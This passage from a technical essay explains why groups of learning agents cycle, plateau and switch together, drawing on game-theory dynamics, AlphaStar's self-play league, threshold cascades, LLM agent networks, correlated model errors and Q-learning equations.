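where both payoffs are against the group's average play so far. When t is large, even a small difference decides the matter, and the group plays almost purely the best reply to its own past. The longer that past, the more new play it takes to outweigh it. Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat, in *Time average replicator and best reply dynamics*, set out to make this link rigorous.

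Economists had already seen the same behaviour in fictitious play, a learning rule under which each player chooses the best reply to the other's average past play. In 1964 Shapley published a two-player game in which this rule never settles. In its usual version, both players choose from the same three actions, arranged in a circle. The first player earns 1 by matching the second, and the second earns 1 by choosing the action one step ahead of the first player's. The players repeat one pair of actions for a while, then switch to another. Each run is longer than the last, so the averages keep moving too.

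Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer (1995), in *Fictitious play, Shapley polygons, and the replicator equation*, proved that the time averages of replicator play approach the same closed polygon as this kind of best-reply play, both in rock-paper-scissors and in Shapley's game. For b = 2, the polygon follows directly from the doubling of the stays. At the end of a late stay at rock, the group has spent 4/7 of all its time on rock, 2/7 on scissors and 1/7 on paper. Against that mixture, rock earns 2/7 − 2 × 1/7 = 0 and paper earns 4/7 − 2 × 2/7 = 0. Rock and paper now earn the same, which is why the group switches then. The average keeps moving around a triangle whose corners are mixtures of this kind, so averaging over the past doesn't remove the cycle, although it would with b = 1.

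### How noise limits the stays

In a real group, no action can persist at a share of 10⁻³⁹. Suppose that mistakes or deliberate exploration keep every action's share at ε or more. The next action then starts from at least ε and grows at rate 1, and the stay ends once it reaches about 10%, so a stay cannot last much longer than ln(0.1/ε). This limit is 4.6 time units if ε is one in a thousand, 11.5 if it is one in a million and 25 if it is one in a trillion. The stays therefore stop getting longer, and the group repeats a regular cycle.

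Halving ε adds only about 0.7 time units to a stay. When a group of ten had to wait for four agents to err together, halving the error rate made the wait about 14 times as long. An experimenter who can adjust the amount of exploration can therefore clearly tell the two mechanisms apart.

Forgetting has a similar effect to noise. Sato and Crutchfield (2002), in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, studied two rock-paper-scissors learners whose memory of past rewards fades at a rate α. In their equations, the logarithm of the ratio between two action probabilities rises with the payoff difference and decays at rate α, so it cannot exceed the largest payoff difference multiplied by the agents' learning sensitivity and divided by α. With α = 0.01, they found stable repeating cycles for some payoffs and chaos for others.

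Limiting how long stays can last also weakens the contrast between stays and switches. With b = 2 and ε at one in a million, each stay is only about four times as long as the switch that follows it, which looks more like a slow oscillation than a plateau and a sudden shift. The contrast is sharper when losses are larger. With b = 100, a stay lasts about 9 time units and the switch about 0.13, a ratio of roughly 70, because anyone still playing rock loses heavily as soon as paper starts to spread. In a noisy group, then, this kind of cycling produces long plateaus and abrupt shifts only when a loss lowers an agent's payoff far more than a win raises it.

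In a small group, there may be a time when no agent plays the next action in the cycle. The cycle then stalls until an agent tries that action, so the length of the stay again depends on chance.

### Chaos and bursts

A cycle in one group is easy to predict after a few turns, but two learners with separate policies can be much harder to predict. In *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002) varied each player's payoff for a tie in rock-paper-scissors. When a tie gave both players zero, all the paths they simulated were regular. When one player gained 0.25 from a tie and the other lost 0.25, the game was still zero-sum, but some starting points led to chaos, in which tiny differences between two starts grow exponentially. From the most chaotic start they list for that game, a small difference doubled about every 14 time units. Regular and chaotic paths lay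 so close together that nobody could tell in advance which kind a given start would produce.

When the tie payoffs no longer cancelled out, the players passed from near-pure rock to paper to scissors, as in the one-group game with b above 1. The stays lengthened linearly rather than exponentially. They lengthened smoothly if the two tie payoffs added up to slightly less than zero, but varied irregularly around the rising trend if the sum was slightly above zero. Chaotic learners can therefore produce widely scattered dwell times without chance, which makes such scatter weaker evidence of the chance escape it normally points to. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to restart the learners from exactly the same state, without noise, and see whether the same sequence came back.

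Rock-paper-scissors might be a special case, so Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, tested how common such behaviour is by drawing two-player games at random, with 50 possible moves per player. Their learners settled when the payoffs were close to zero-sum and memory was short. When the two players' payoffs were unrelated and memory was long, the learners usually kept changing, either in repeating cycles or chaotically. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) reports chaos with only two moves per player, though in a simpler and more predictable form.

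Galla and Farmer observed that the players' payoffs were intermittent, with calm stretches broken by bursts of rapid change. They also observed that in some games the players followed a complicated path for a long time and then suddenly collapsed to a fixed point, a collective shift that happens once and ends the movement.

But some of this behaviour depends on idealised agents. In the most complex runs, the probability of a move could fall to 10⁻⁷² before rising again. A player who made a billion moves a second for the age of the universe would almost certainly never choose it. The move can return in the model because players update their score for every move, including those they don't play. Agents that learn only from the moves they try could not notice that such a move had become profitable.

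### Cycling in trained game players

AlphaStar is the best-documented case in which developers expected a large trained system to cycle and designed its training to prevent this. DeepMind trained it to play StarCraft II, a war game where most armies have a counter. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains that an agent that keeps learning to beat its latest self may forget how to beat earlier versions, and then cycle.

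The usual remedy for cycling is fictitious self-play, in which an agent trains against a mixture of all its past versions. This method wastes games on opponents the agent already beats. AlphaStar's developers therefore added prioritised sampling, which picks each past opponent with probability proportional to (1 − w)ᵏ, where w is the agent's win rate against it. With k = 2, an opponent that the agent beats half the time is picked 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time.

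In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues compared these schemes in a simplified setting. Plain self-play reached a rating of 1,519, close to the best mixture's 1,540, while uniform fictitious self-play reached only 1,143. But the plain self-play agent won an average of only 46% of games against the past version it did worst against, compared with about 70% for the other schemes. This is evidence of forgetting but hardly of full cycling, because an agent cycling through rock, paper and scissors would lose nearly every game to one of its past versions.

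The full system was a league of 12 learning agents that produced almost 900 saved players in 44 days. Some of the agents, called exploiters, existed only to find weaknesses in the others. Vinyals and colleagues counted the rock-paper-scissors triples across the whole league, requiring each player in a triple to beat the next at least 70% of the time. About 3,000,000 triples included an exploiter, and only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. Despite the many cycles in the game, the main agents made steady progress, with newer ones consistently beating older ones.

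The league may be only part of the explanation. The developers also penalised the agents throughout training for departing from a model of human play, and DeepMind describes imitation of humans as another guard against forgetting.

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) gave a general account of when self-play should cycle. They proposed that the games people enjoy have few cycles among very weak strategies, many among middling ones, and few among the strongest. Such a game looks like a spinning top when drawn with skill as height and the amount of cycling as width. A learner that starts in the wide middle can circle for a long time, but one that gets near the top has few cycles left to go through.

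To test this, they sampled about 1,000 programs for each of several real games and recorded how each program did against every other. They then used these results to simulate learning. A population began with the weakest programs, and at each step a newcomer that beat the population on average replaced the oldest member. Small populations cycled, but above a critical size, populations reached the strongest program in almost all the games. No population was large enough to do so in an artificial game made purely of cycles, while a population of one was enough in a game with a strict ranking.

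The newcomer in these simulations was always the weakest program that qualified. Czarnecki and colleagues chose this rule to offset a bias towards strong programs in their sample, but it also makes cycling more likely, because a stronger newcomer would more often escape a cycle. Their critical sizes therefore do not apply directly to real training. There is broader evidence for the shape itself. *JiangJun* (2023) found it in more than 10,000 games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, between human players. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) found broad support for it in the results of matches among 888 AlphaStar players.

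Recent results on neural networks are mixed. Savcı trained networks by plain self-play on several board games, froze them, and trained a fresh opponent to exploit each one. On Animal Shogi, a small relative of Japanese chess, the opponent's win rate fell steadily from 52% to 28% as self-play went on. It fell only from 90% to 82% on Connect Four and from 97% to 93% on Othello. Pulling the network towards a running average of its past policies lowered the final figures to 43% for Connect Four and 55% for Othello, but made the Animal Shogi player weaker.

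That remedy damps the cycling. In its simplest form, each update moves the policy a fixed fraction of the way toward its past average, so the policy spirals inward instead of looping. The remedy can backfire if the policy changes faster than the reference does. In another game, Savcı used a saved copy of the policy as the reference. When training refreshed the copy every 100 updates, no run collapsed into an easily beaten policy. With 200 updates between refreshes, a quarter of the runs collapsed, and with 800, more than half did.

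In the card game Big 2, the remedy of training against saved earlier policies was unnecessary. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) compared it with training against the current policy, which did better on all three reported comparisons, by 90.1% to 88.7% on the first. *AgilePE* (2026), a study of drones that chase each other, still lists cycling and forgetting among the risks of plain self-play. Developers in 2026 thus treat cycling as a problem in some games but not others, and they have no reliable way to tell which in advance.

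### Telling a cycle from progress

Many training reports compare each new version only with the one before it, which cannot reveal a cycle. A rock-paper-scissors player that moves from rock to paper to scissors and back beats its predecessor every time, but it loses to the version two steps back and ties with the version three steps back. Developers therefore need to save versions regularly and play each new one against all the saved ones. If the agent is making progress, the newest version beats them all, whereas in a cycle its results rise and fall as the opponents get older.

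The mixture of saved players that is hardest to exploit summarizes such a table. If old players keep or regain a large weight in this mixture, newer players have not replaced them. In AlphaStar's league, the weight stayed on recent players. One player entered the mixture on day 20 and dropped out five days later, after newer players had overtaken it.

A very long cycle can pass even this test. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that Go contains cycles of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In the cycle they construct, each strategy beats all the earlier ones, until the last loses to the first. These strategies are contrived and play badly, but an agent moving through them in order would beat its entire history for as long as anyone trained it, without getting any better at Go.

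Testing against opponents from outside the training process is a safer way to measure progress. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs that fight for control of a simulated computer. In each round, the model had to produce a program that could defeat all the previous winners. They credit this requirement with preventing cycles. They then tested the winners against programs written by humans, which had not been used in training. A program evolved against a single opponent beat only about 28% of the human-written programs, but the winners became more general over further rounds, which is direct evidence of one-way progress.

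Training a new exploiter against an agent is another external measure of its progress, but a flat curve can mean either that the agent is cycling or that it is stuck, since both can leave it equally easy to exploit. Savcı attributes the flat curves for Connect Four and Othello to cycling, and the equally flat curve for the board game Hex to a learner too weak for the game. Matches against saved versions of the agent would distinguish the two cases.

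When there are no saved versions to replay, records of behaviour allow a cruder check. A cycling group revisits its earlier plateaus, usually in the same order, as simple Q-learners sometimes do. A group making one-way progress, like the players in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, does not return to earlier stages. The check requires a record at least one full turn long. With b = 2 and no noise, each turn takes about eight times as long as the one before, so an observer who arrives late may see only one plateau or one switch.

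## Why many agents switch at once

Unlike the ten identical agents in the earlier example, agents in a real group want and see different things, so they could just as well leave a fragile state one at a time. They may leave together because each is waiting for enough others to move, because one agent's change alters which actions benefit the rest, because they copy one another, or because something outside the group affects them all.

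### Waiting for enough others

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) described a crowd that might riot. A person's threshold is the number of others who must join before they do. Joining is safer in a large riot than in a small one, so cautious people have high thresholds. Granovetter applied the same reasoning to strikes, migration and walking out of boring lectures.

In a crowd of 100 agents, the thresholds for joining a riot are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The agent with threshold 0 acts unprompted, which is enough for the agent with threshold 1. Those two are enough for the agent with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined. If the threshold of 1 were 2 instead, the first agent would still act, but nobody would join. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter imagined newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the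 second as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker among them. Because nearly identical groups can behave in opposite ways, a group's behavior is a poor guide to what its members are like.

Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, give the general condition for everyone to join. For every number L from zero to one less than the group size, more than L agents must have thresholds of L or below. Thresholds drawn at random can easily fail this condition. Granovetter considered crowds of 100 drawn at random from a large population in which each threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common. About 37% of such crowds contain nobody with threshold 0, and another 14% contain one such agent but nobody with threshold 1. So just over half of these crowds end with at most one rioter.

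Although the 100-agent cascade is complete, it isn't sudden, because one agent joins per round from start to finish. A sudden shift needs thresholds that bunch together. If F(r) is the share of agents with thresholds at or below r, and r(t) is the share that has joined by round t, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)).

Granovetter applied this to thresholds that follow a bell curve with a mean of 25%. When the standard deviation is below about 12.2 percentage points, the riot stops at 6% of the crowd or less. Just above that value, nearly everyone joins. In a very large crowd with a standard deviation of 12.5, the equation gives:

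| Round | Share that has joined |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 4 | 5% |
| 8 | 7% |
| 12 | 9% |
| 15 | 14% |
| 16 | 19% |
| 17 | 31% |
| 18 | 68% |
| 19 | over 99% |

The critical spread, 12.2, is a bifurcation at which the equilibrium near 6% disappears. Just past it, the share of agents that have switched still grows slowly around 6%, which explains the slow rounds in the table. A spread closer to 12.2 would make the plateau longer but hardly change the final rush.

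Agents with fixed thresholds join in a set order, each soon after the number already acting reaches its threshold. Restarting the same group should reproduce the same cascade, and removing one early joiner may stop it.

Real agents are less exact, and Macy and Evtushenko found that a little randomness makes the outcome more predictable. They let an agent with threshold T act with probability

1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L))),

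where L is the percentage of the group already acting and a larger m means less randomness. With m = 0.2, an agent with threshold 2 acts 45% of the time when only one agent in 100 has acted, so a missing threshold of 1 hardly matters.

A random mistake can also provide the first mover that a group lacks. Suppose each agent in a group of 100 has a threshold of exactly 1, so it acts only after another agent has. Without mistakes, nobody would ever act. If each agent acts by mistake once in 100,000 rounds, the group waits about 1,000 rounds on average, and then the other 99 join in the next round. A group ten times as large waits only about 100 rounds, because any one agent can start the cascade. By contrast, a larger group waited far longer when several errors had to coincide.

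### Rewards that tie learners together

Agents can switch together without observing one another at all. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, studied two Q-learners, Alice and Bob, who each start a round with two dollars and either invest them in a common pool or keep them. The pool grows by a factor g between 1 and 2, and the two then split it equally. With g = 1.8, the payoffs are:

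| | Invest | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 3.6, 3.6 | 1.8, 3.8 |
| Keep | 3.8, 1.8 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because keeping yields 0.2 more whatever the other does. Each learner has one estimate for investing and one for keeping. It usually takes the action with the higher estimate, but with probability ε it picks at random. With ε = 0.1, it tries the action with the lower estimate in only 5% of rounds.

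Suppose Alice and Bob are both investing. Alice occasionally keeps her money and earns 3.8, so her estimate for keeping slowly rises until it exceeds her estimate for investing, and she starts to keep. Bob now earns only 1.8 from investing, so his estimate for investing drops quickly and he starts to keep too. Both then earn 2, which lowers their estimates for keeping. But Alice's estimate for investing has barely changed, because she has hardly tried it since Bob switched. Investing soon looks better to both again, and they return to it at almost the same time, before Alice can learn how little it earns against a partner who keeps.

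Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. Alice and Bob experiment independently and exchange no messages, but each one's payoff depends on what both do, so their estimates rise and fall together. It requires infrequent experiments. In a continuous-time version where both learners start with the same estimates, the cooperative pattern exists only if ε is below

1 − √((2 − g)/g).

That limit is two thirds for g = 1.8 but slightly under a tenth for g = 1.1. In simulations, learners with different starting estimates behaved chaotically but stayed near a similar mixture of investing and keeping.

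Telling each learner what the other action would have earned helps identify this cause, because both estimates then stay up to date and the coupling disappears. Banchio and Mantegazza proved that learners who update all their estimates at the same rate learn the dominant action, the one that earns the most whatever the others do. This explains why, in simulations by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes in 2022, firms that updated only their estimate for the price they had charged ended up with prices above the competitive level, while firms that updated their estimates for every price did not. Replacing Bob with a partner who never adapts should also end the cycle, because Alice would then settle on her best reply.

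Spontaneous coupling explains why the two learners switch soon after each other, but it explains long plateaus less well. Banchio and Mantegazza's simulated learners switched back and forth often enough for the cycle to show within 500 rounds. Under other settings, out-of-date estimates can keep a group from switching for much longer, as in the pair of learners whose cooperation collapsed after two million steps.

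### Copying, and who sees whom

When agents copy what they see, their network of contacts determines how far and how fast a change spreads. In 2002, Watts adapted Granovetter's threshold model to networks by having each agent switch once a set fraction of its own contacts have switched. With a threshold of 18%, an agent with five contacts will switch after one of them does, but an agent with six will not. Adding links therefore helps a cascade at first, by connecting the group, but suppresses it once agents have many contacts, as *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades* (2026) explains. Diseases spread differently, because one infected contact can infect a person however many healthy contacts that person has.

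Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, measured how language-model agents respond to their contacts by telling a single agent how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post and asking whether it would share the post too. They asked each question 200 times. When 2 of 10 accounts had shared the post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, which is the same fraction, it shared the post between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Watts's assumption of a fixed fraction therefore fails for these agents.

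Baumann and Starnini used the measured responses to predict cascades in networks of 1,000 agents, and the predictions closely matched full simulations, including the points where cascades took off. On a sparse network, a post about gun ownership reached about 73% of the agents when 1.6% shared it at the start. An agent with three contacts shared this post 82% of the time after one contact had done so. For the other three posts, that figure was at most 23%, and their reach on that network grew smoothly with the number of initial sharers.

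This is good evidence that individual agents' responses can produce a sudden collective change. But all the agents ran on one small model, with instructions to maximise engagement, and they could not take back a share. The experiment therefore doesn't show how long such a group would stay in one state if its members could reverse their decisions.

In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026), up to 100,000 simulated agents met in pairs and tried to choose the same word. The agents' choice rules came from four language models. When each agent had only four contacts, agents based on QwQ-32B took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long to reach consensus as when any agent could meet any other. With 16 contacts each, they never took more than 1.8 times as long. Agents based on Llama did not follow this pattern and sometimes agreed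 faster on the sparse networks.

Passaro and colleagues also compared agents with many contacts (hubs) with agents that had only four or five. The hubs took part in nearly 13 times as many meetings, so if each agent had learned only from its own experience, the other agents would have taken nearly 13 times as long to reach a given success rate. Among agents based on GPT-4o, they took at most about 1.8 times as long, and often hardly longer. An agent can succeed only as often as its partners agree with it, so even the hubs have to wait for the rest of the group.

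Hubs can also change how large a committed minority must be to overturn a convention. Direct messages are another way agents can influence one another, and about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in July 2026.

When a change spreads by copying, an agent's contacts tend to switch before it does, and distant agents switch later. Cutting links should therefore delay or confine the change. To test whether lasting ties matter, Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the links before every meeting but kept each agent's number of contacts the same. Sparse networks had enabled agreement in some groups that could not agree when any agent could meet any other, and this advantage depended on agents keeping the same neighbours.

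### One cause acting on all

Agents that never meet can still switch together if they run on the same underlying model. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, gave true-or-false judgements to copies of four small language models in separate runs, with no contact between them. The errors of two copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.40 for copies of different models. (Independent errors would have a correlation of 0, and identical errors 1.)

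If N agents have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth only

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent agents. With ρ = 0.68, ten agents are worth 1.4, and no number of them is worth more than 1.5. The errors that had to coincide in the ten-agent example would also coincide far more often. If each agent errs 5% of the time, a second agent errs in 5% of the cases in which the first does when their errors are independent, but in about 70% of those cases when ρ = 0.68.

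Begin and colleagues traced part of the similarity to a training stage that teaches a model to prefer some answers over others. In one family of 8-billion-parameter models, this stage raised the error correlation from 0.56 to 0.80.

Using models from different companies may not be enough to prevent shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one third expected by chance. Models from the same company were somewhat more alike, but more accurate models also made more similar errors, even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models made more similar errors, in all 14 subjects of a harder test. In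 *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 questions, although leaked answers in the training data may have affected some of the questions.

But models may fail together because some questions are hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data of the kind that Kim and colleagues used and allowed for each question's difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. Jo and colleagues also show that this doesn't settle the matter, because researchers estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions that expose it look hard. A group can fail together under either explanation, but the distinction matters more for prevention, because mixing models helps with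 a blind spot that only some of them share but not with a question that is too hard for all of them.

Agents whose answers are correlated would probably react alike, but they switch together only when their shared circumstances change. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, made such a change in a simulated market. When the market commentary was neutral, every order from the language-model traders pushed the price towards the asset's true value. Ross and colleagues then used the commentary to tell all the traders that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. When the true value rose, many traders sold. In markets made up entirely of such traders, the average pricing error was five to seven times the baseline.

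A model update or a faulty task could also make a whole fleet of agents switch at once. The clearest sign of a common cause is that agents switch at the same time whether or not they are in contact, with no delay that grows with distance.

A shared cause can start a pattern that the agents' interactions then maintain or undo. In the simulated freight market of *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), agents running on the same model reached an extreme consensus on the first day. How long the consensus lasted depended on the market's rules, because prices, capacities and ratings responded to the agents' actions.

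### When variety helps and when it hurts

Differences among agents can start a cascade or stop it before everyone joins. If everyone in Granovetter's crowd has a threshold of exactly 25%, nobody moves. If thresholds vary around that average, some people move early, and with a standard deviation of 12.5 points nearly everyone joins. A much wider spread also creates holdouts, so with a standard deviation of 100 points only about two thirds join, and the share falls towards half as the spread grows.

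In Watts's model, variety in the number of contacts makes a group harder to tip, according to *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a review of how things spread through networks. But in Baumann and Starnini's model, cascades generally started more easily on networks with hubs. Their well-connected agents needed a smaller fraction of their contacts to share before sharing themselves, which removes the resistance that hubs have in Watts's model.

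Mixing models or roles reduces the risk that a common cause will make many agents switch at once. Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, which lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.60 to 0.44 without a detectable loss of accuracy. But a mixed group may also include one agent that is more willing than the rest to try something new, and if the others are waiting for a first mover, that agent is enough to make them switch. Whether variety makes a group safer therefore depends on whether a common cause or a first mover is more likely to trigger a switch.

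### Why moving together proves so little

A record of behaviour alone is often not enough to tell these causes apart. Manski (1991) named this the reflection problem in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*. A group's average behaviour is calculated from what its members do, so it changes when they change, whether or not they are responding to the average.

A simplified version of Manski's model shows the difficulty. Let an agent's behaviour change by

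y = βȳ + γz,

where ȳ is the average change in the group and z is 1 if the agent has received a software update and 0 if it hasn't. The number β measures how strongly agents influence one another, and γ measures the direct effect of the update. If everyone receives the update, each agent changes by γ/(1 − β). Three very different groups can then look identical, but updating only half of each group separates them:

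| Influence β | Direct effect γ | Change if all are updated | Half updated: agents with the update | Half updated: agents without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Agents in the first group ignore one another, while in the third group nearly all of the change comes from mutual influence. An operator cannot distinguish the two groups by updating every agent at once, however much data this produces. A staggered update, in which half of the agents go first, can distinguish them because only influence from the others can change the agents still waiting. This test works well provided that the operator chooses the order at random and the two halves stay in contact.

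Isolated control groups, in which agents run the same model on the same tasks without contact with one another, show whether a shift needed interaction. Begin and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of this kind. The errors of Llama agents had a correlation of 0.70 when the agents traded in a common market and could see the price, and 0.59 when they worked alone. The two set-ups also differed in other ways, but most of the similarity in errors evidently arose without interaction.

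In randomised exposure, a direct test of copying, the experimenter decides at random which agents see which others, or what each agent hears about them. Baumann and Starnini did something close to this by writing the number of sharing contacts into the question. Nothing else changed, so the agent's response to that number was an effect of social information. Researchers can seldom do this with people outside small experiments, but they can put thousands of such questions to a language model.

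A further experiment can separate copying from the effect of linked rewards. Hiding the other agents' actions without changing the payoffs should stop copying, but coupling through rewards should continue. Showing the actions while making each agent's payoffs independent of what the others do should stop that coupling but still allow copying.

Manski proved that behaviour alone cannot reveal which others a person responds to. With software agents, researchers can at least use message logs to see who was in contact with whom, which most records of people don't include. But agents that exchange messages often also share a model or a task, so a message that comes just before a switch may have had no effect on it.

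## Simple learning algorithms studied through their equations

When the agents are simple programs, researchers can write down every quantity that changes as the agents learn. They can then check whether a plateau is an equilibrium or just a period of slow change, which they can seldom tell from a record of behaviour. The clearest example is the two Q-learners whose cooperation collapsed after about two million steps.

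### Two Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma

A Q-learner keeps an estimate, Q, of what each action is worth, counting later rewards as well as the next one. After taking action a and receiving reward r, it updates the estimate for that action:

new Q(a) = Q(a) + α × [r + γ × (highest current Q) − Q(a)].

The learning rate α is the fraction of the error in brackets that the agent corrects each time. The discount factor γ is the weight the agent gives to the future, and at zero it ignores the future entirely. The estimate for the action it did not take does not change.

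The agent then chooses by the softmax rule, another name for the logit rule, here with estimates in place of payoffs. It gives action a the probability

e^(Q(a)/T) / (sum of e^(Q(b)/T) over all actions b).

A higher temperature T means more exploration. With two actions, the choice probabilities at a given T depend only on the gap between the two estimates. At T = 1, an action is chosen 27% of the time if its estimate is 1 below the other's, 0.7% if it is 5 below, and 0.005% if it is 10 below.

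Goll and colleagues had two such agents play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, using a learning rate of 0.01, a temperature of 1 and a discount factor of 0.8. The agents could not condition their moves on earlier rounds. In one run, Agent 1 started by cooperating 50% of the time and Agent 2 48%. Their policies settled within a few hundred steps, with Agent 2 almost always defecting, and hardly changed until about step 70,000. From then on, both agents kept swinging between high and low cooperation.

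In the two-million-step run, the agents started at 90% and 70% and soon cooperated almost all the time. They later dropped into the same lopsided plateau as the other pair, then started to oscillate. These are single runs of a random process, and the timing varies from run to run.

### How a neglected estimate delays the change

In the 70,000-step run, all the estimates start near zero and rise. Defection brings a higher reward, so its estimates rise faster and both agents cooperate less. Agent 2, which starts slightly less cooperative, soon almost stops cooperating. Against a constant defector, Agent 1 receives 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Adding discounted future rewards gives target values of 4 for cooperating and 5 for defecting, and at that difference Agent 1 cooperates 27% of the time.

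Agent 2's partner now cooperates fairly often. Agent 2's target values are about 9.1 for cooperation and 10.4 for defection, so with accurate estimates it would cooperate about a fifth of the time. Its estimate for defection approaches the target quickly, because an estimate updated every step covers half the distance to a fixed target in about 350 steps. Its estimate for cooperation stays near its old value, because Agent 2 rarely cooperates and so rarely updates it.

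A rough calculation shows how long this can last. If the neglected estimate is g below the other one, the agent tries the neglected action about once in e^g steps. Each try moves the estimate by αd, where d is its distance from its target, and this makes the next try slightly more likely. The waits between tries therefore shrink by a roughly constant factor and add up to about

e^g / (αd).

Gaps of 8.5 and 12.5 are enough to reproduce the two observed waits:

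| Gap g | Steps per try at first | Distance to target d | Total wait (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | 4,900 | 7.2 | 68,000 |
| 12.5 | 270,000 | 14.5 | 1.9 million |
| 16.1 | 9.8 million | 18.1 | 54 million |

The middle row shows mutual cooperation, where the neglected action is defection. Steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15 and a single defection is worth 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 17, but the agent's estimate for defection is only about 2.5. About three quarters of the wait passes during the first ten defections.

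The last row helps settle a discrepancy in Goll and colleagues' paper, which gives the longest wait in the noise-free equations as 40 million steps in a caption and four billion in the text. In that case, both agents start by cooperating 90% of the time. The estimate for defection starts at −1.1 and can only rise, while the estimate for cooperation cannot exceed 15, so the gap never exceeds 16.1. The wait therefore has an upper limit of between 50 and 60 million steps, which is consistent with the caption and rules out the figure in the text.

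These waits are more regular than the wait for a chance escape, which has a standard deviation about as large as its mean, because they build up from many small steps. For a gap of 12.5 and one lagging agent, the standard deviation is about a quarter of the mean. But the gap's size depends on chance events in the first few hundred steps, and one extra unit of gap makes the wait about two and a half times as long. To see the regularity, an experimenter has to restart the agents from the same estimates, not just the same policies.

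The plateau ends when Agent 2's estimate for cooperation has nearly caught up. Agent 2 then cooperates more, which raises both of Agent 1's target values. Agent 1 is mostly defecting, so its estimate for defection rises first and its cooperation drops almost to zero. Agent 2 now earns less from defecting, so its estimate for defection falls towards its estimate for cooperation, and it cooperates even more. The agents have swapped roles, and the process repeats with a shorter period. These two agents take turns, unlike Alice and Bob in Banchio and Mantegazza's investment game, whose lagging estimates made them switch together.

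The plateaus depend heavily on agents neglecting one of their actions, as two changes to the set-up show. When Goll and colleagues started every estimate at 25, the most that any policy could earn, the plateaus did not occur. Whichever action the agent takes then earns less than its estimate, so the estimate falls and the agent keeps trying both actions. A minimum rate of exploration would also help. If the agents in the two-million-step run tried defection in at least 5% of steps, whatever its estimate, the wait would be about 4,000 steps by the same arithmetic.

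More regular exploration doesn't always lead to defection, however. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, studied learners that explore as Alice and Bob do, picking at random with probability ε. In their prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs the agent c and gives its partner b. A mostly cooperative state, in which both actions have equal estimates, attracts learners that start optimistic if

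ε < 1 − √(c/b).

For b = 2 and c = 1, the limit is about 0.29. Banchio and Mantegazza's limit for Alice and Bob has the same formula, because investing in their game has a cost-to-benefit ratio of (2 − g)/g, where g is the growth factor of the pool. In the noise-free equations, the learners never leave this cooperative state. The state disappears if ε rises above the limit, so cooperation collapses because of a bifurcation, not just because a lagging estimate eventually catches up.

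### Why earlier equations missed the plateaus

Researchers had been writing equations for Q-learners since 2003, and those equations predict nothing like a two-million-step plateau. In their derivation, Tuyls and colleagues implicitly assumed that an agent updates the estimates for all its actions at every step. The term with the discount factor is then the same for both actions and cancels out. The gap between the estimate for defection and the one for cooperation changes on average by

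α × (payoff of defecting − payoff of cooperating − gap).

With α = 0.01, the gap moves about two thirds of the way to its target in 100 steps, so the policies converge within a few hundred. The reward for defecting is 1 + x higher than for cooperating when the partner cooperates with probability x. The agents therefore settle where x = 1/(1 + e^(1+x)), at about 23% cooperation.

Kaisers and Tuyls noticed the mismatch in 2010 and responded by changing the algorithm to fit the equations. Their version divides the learning rate by the probability of the action, so rarely tried actions get larger updates. Agents that average thousands of rounds before each update also follow the older equations closely, because they try every action many times in each batch. Both algorithms are usable, but they differ from ordinary Q-learning.

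Goll and colleagues kept the algorithm and corrected the equations, multiplying each expected update by the probability that the agent takes the action:

expected change in Q(a) = α × (probability of a) × [expected reward + γ × (highest current Q) − Q(a)].

The joint state now consists of four numbers, two estimates for each agent, whereas the older equations used only two cooperation probabilities. Two pairs of agents with identical policies can therefore behave very differently later. The new equations reproduce the plateaus, their rough lengths and the oscillations.

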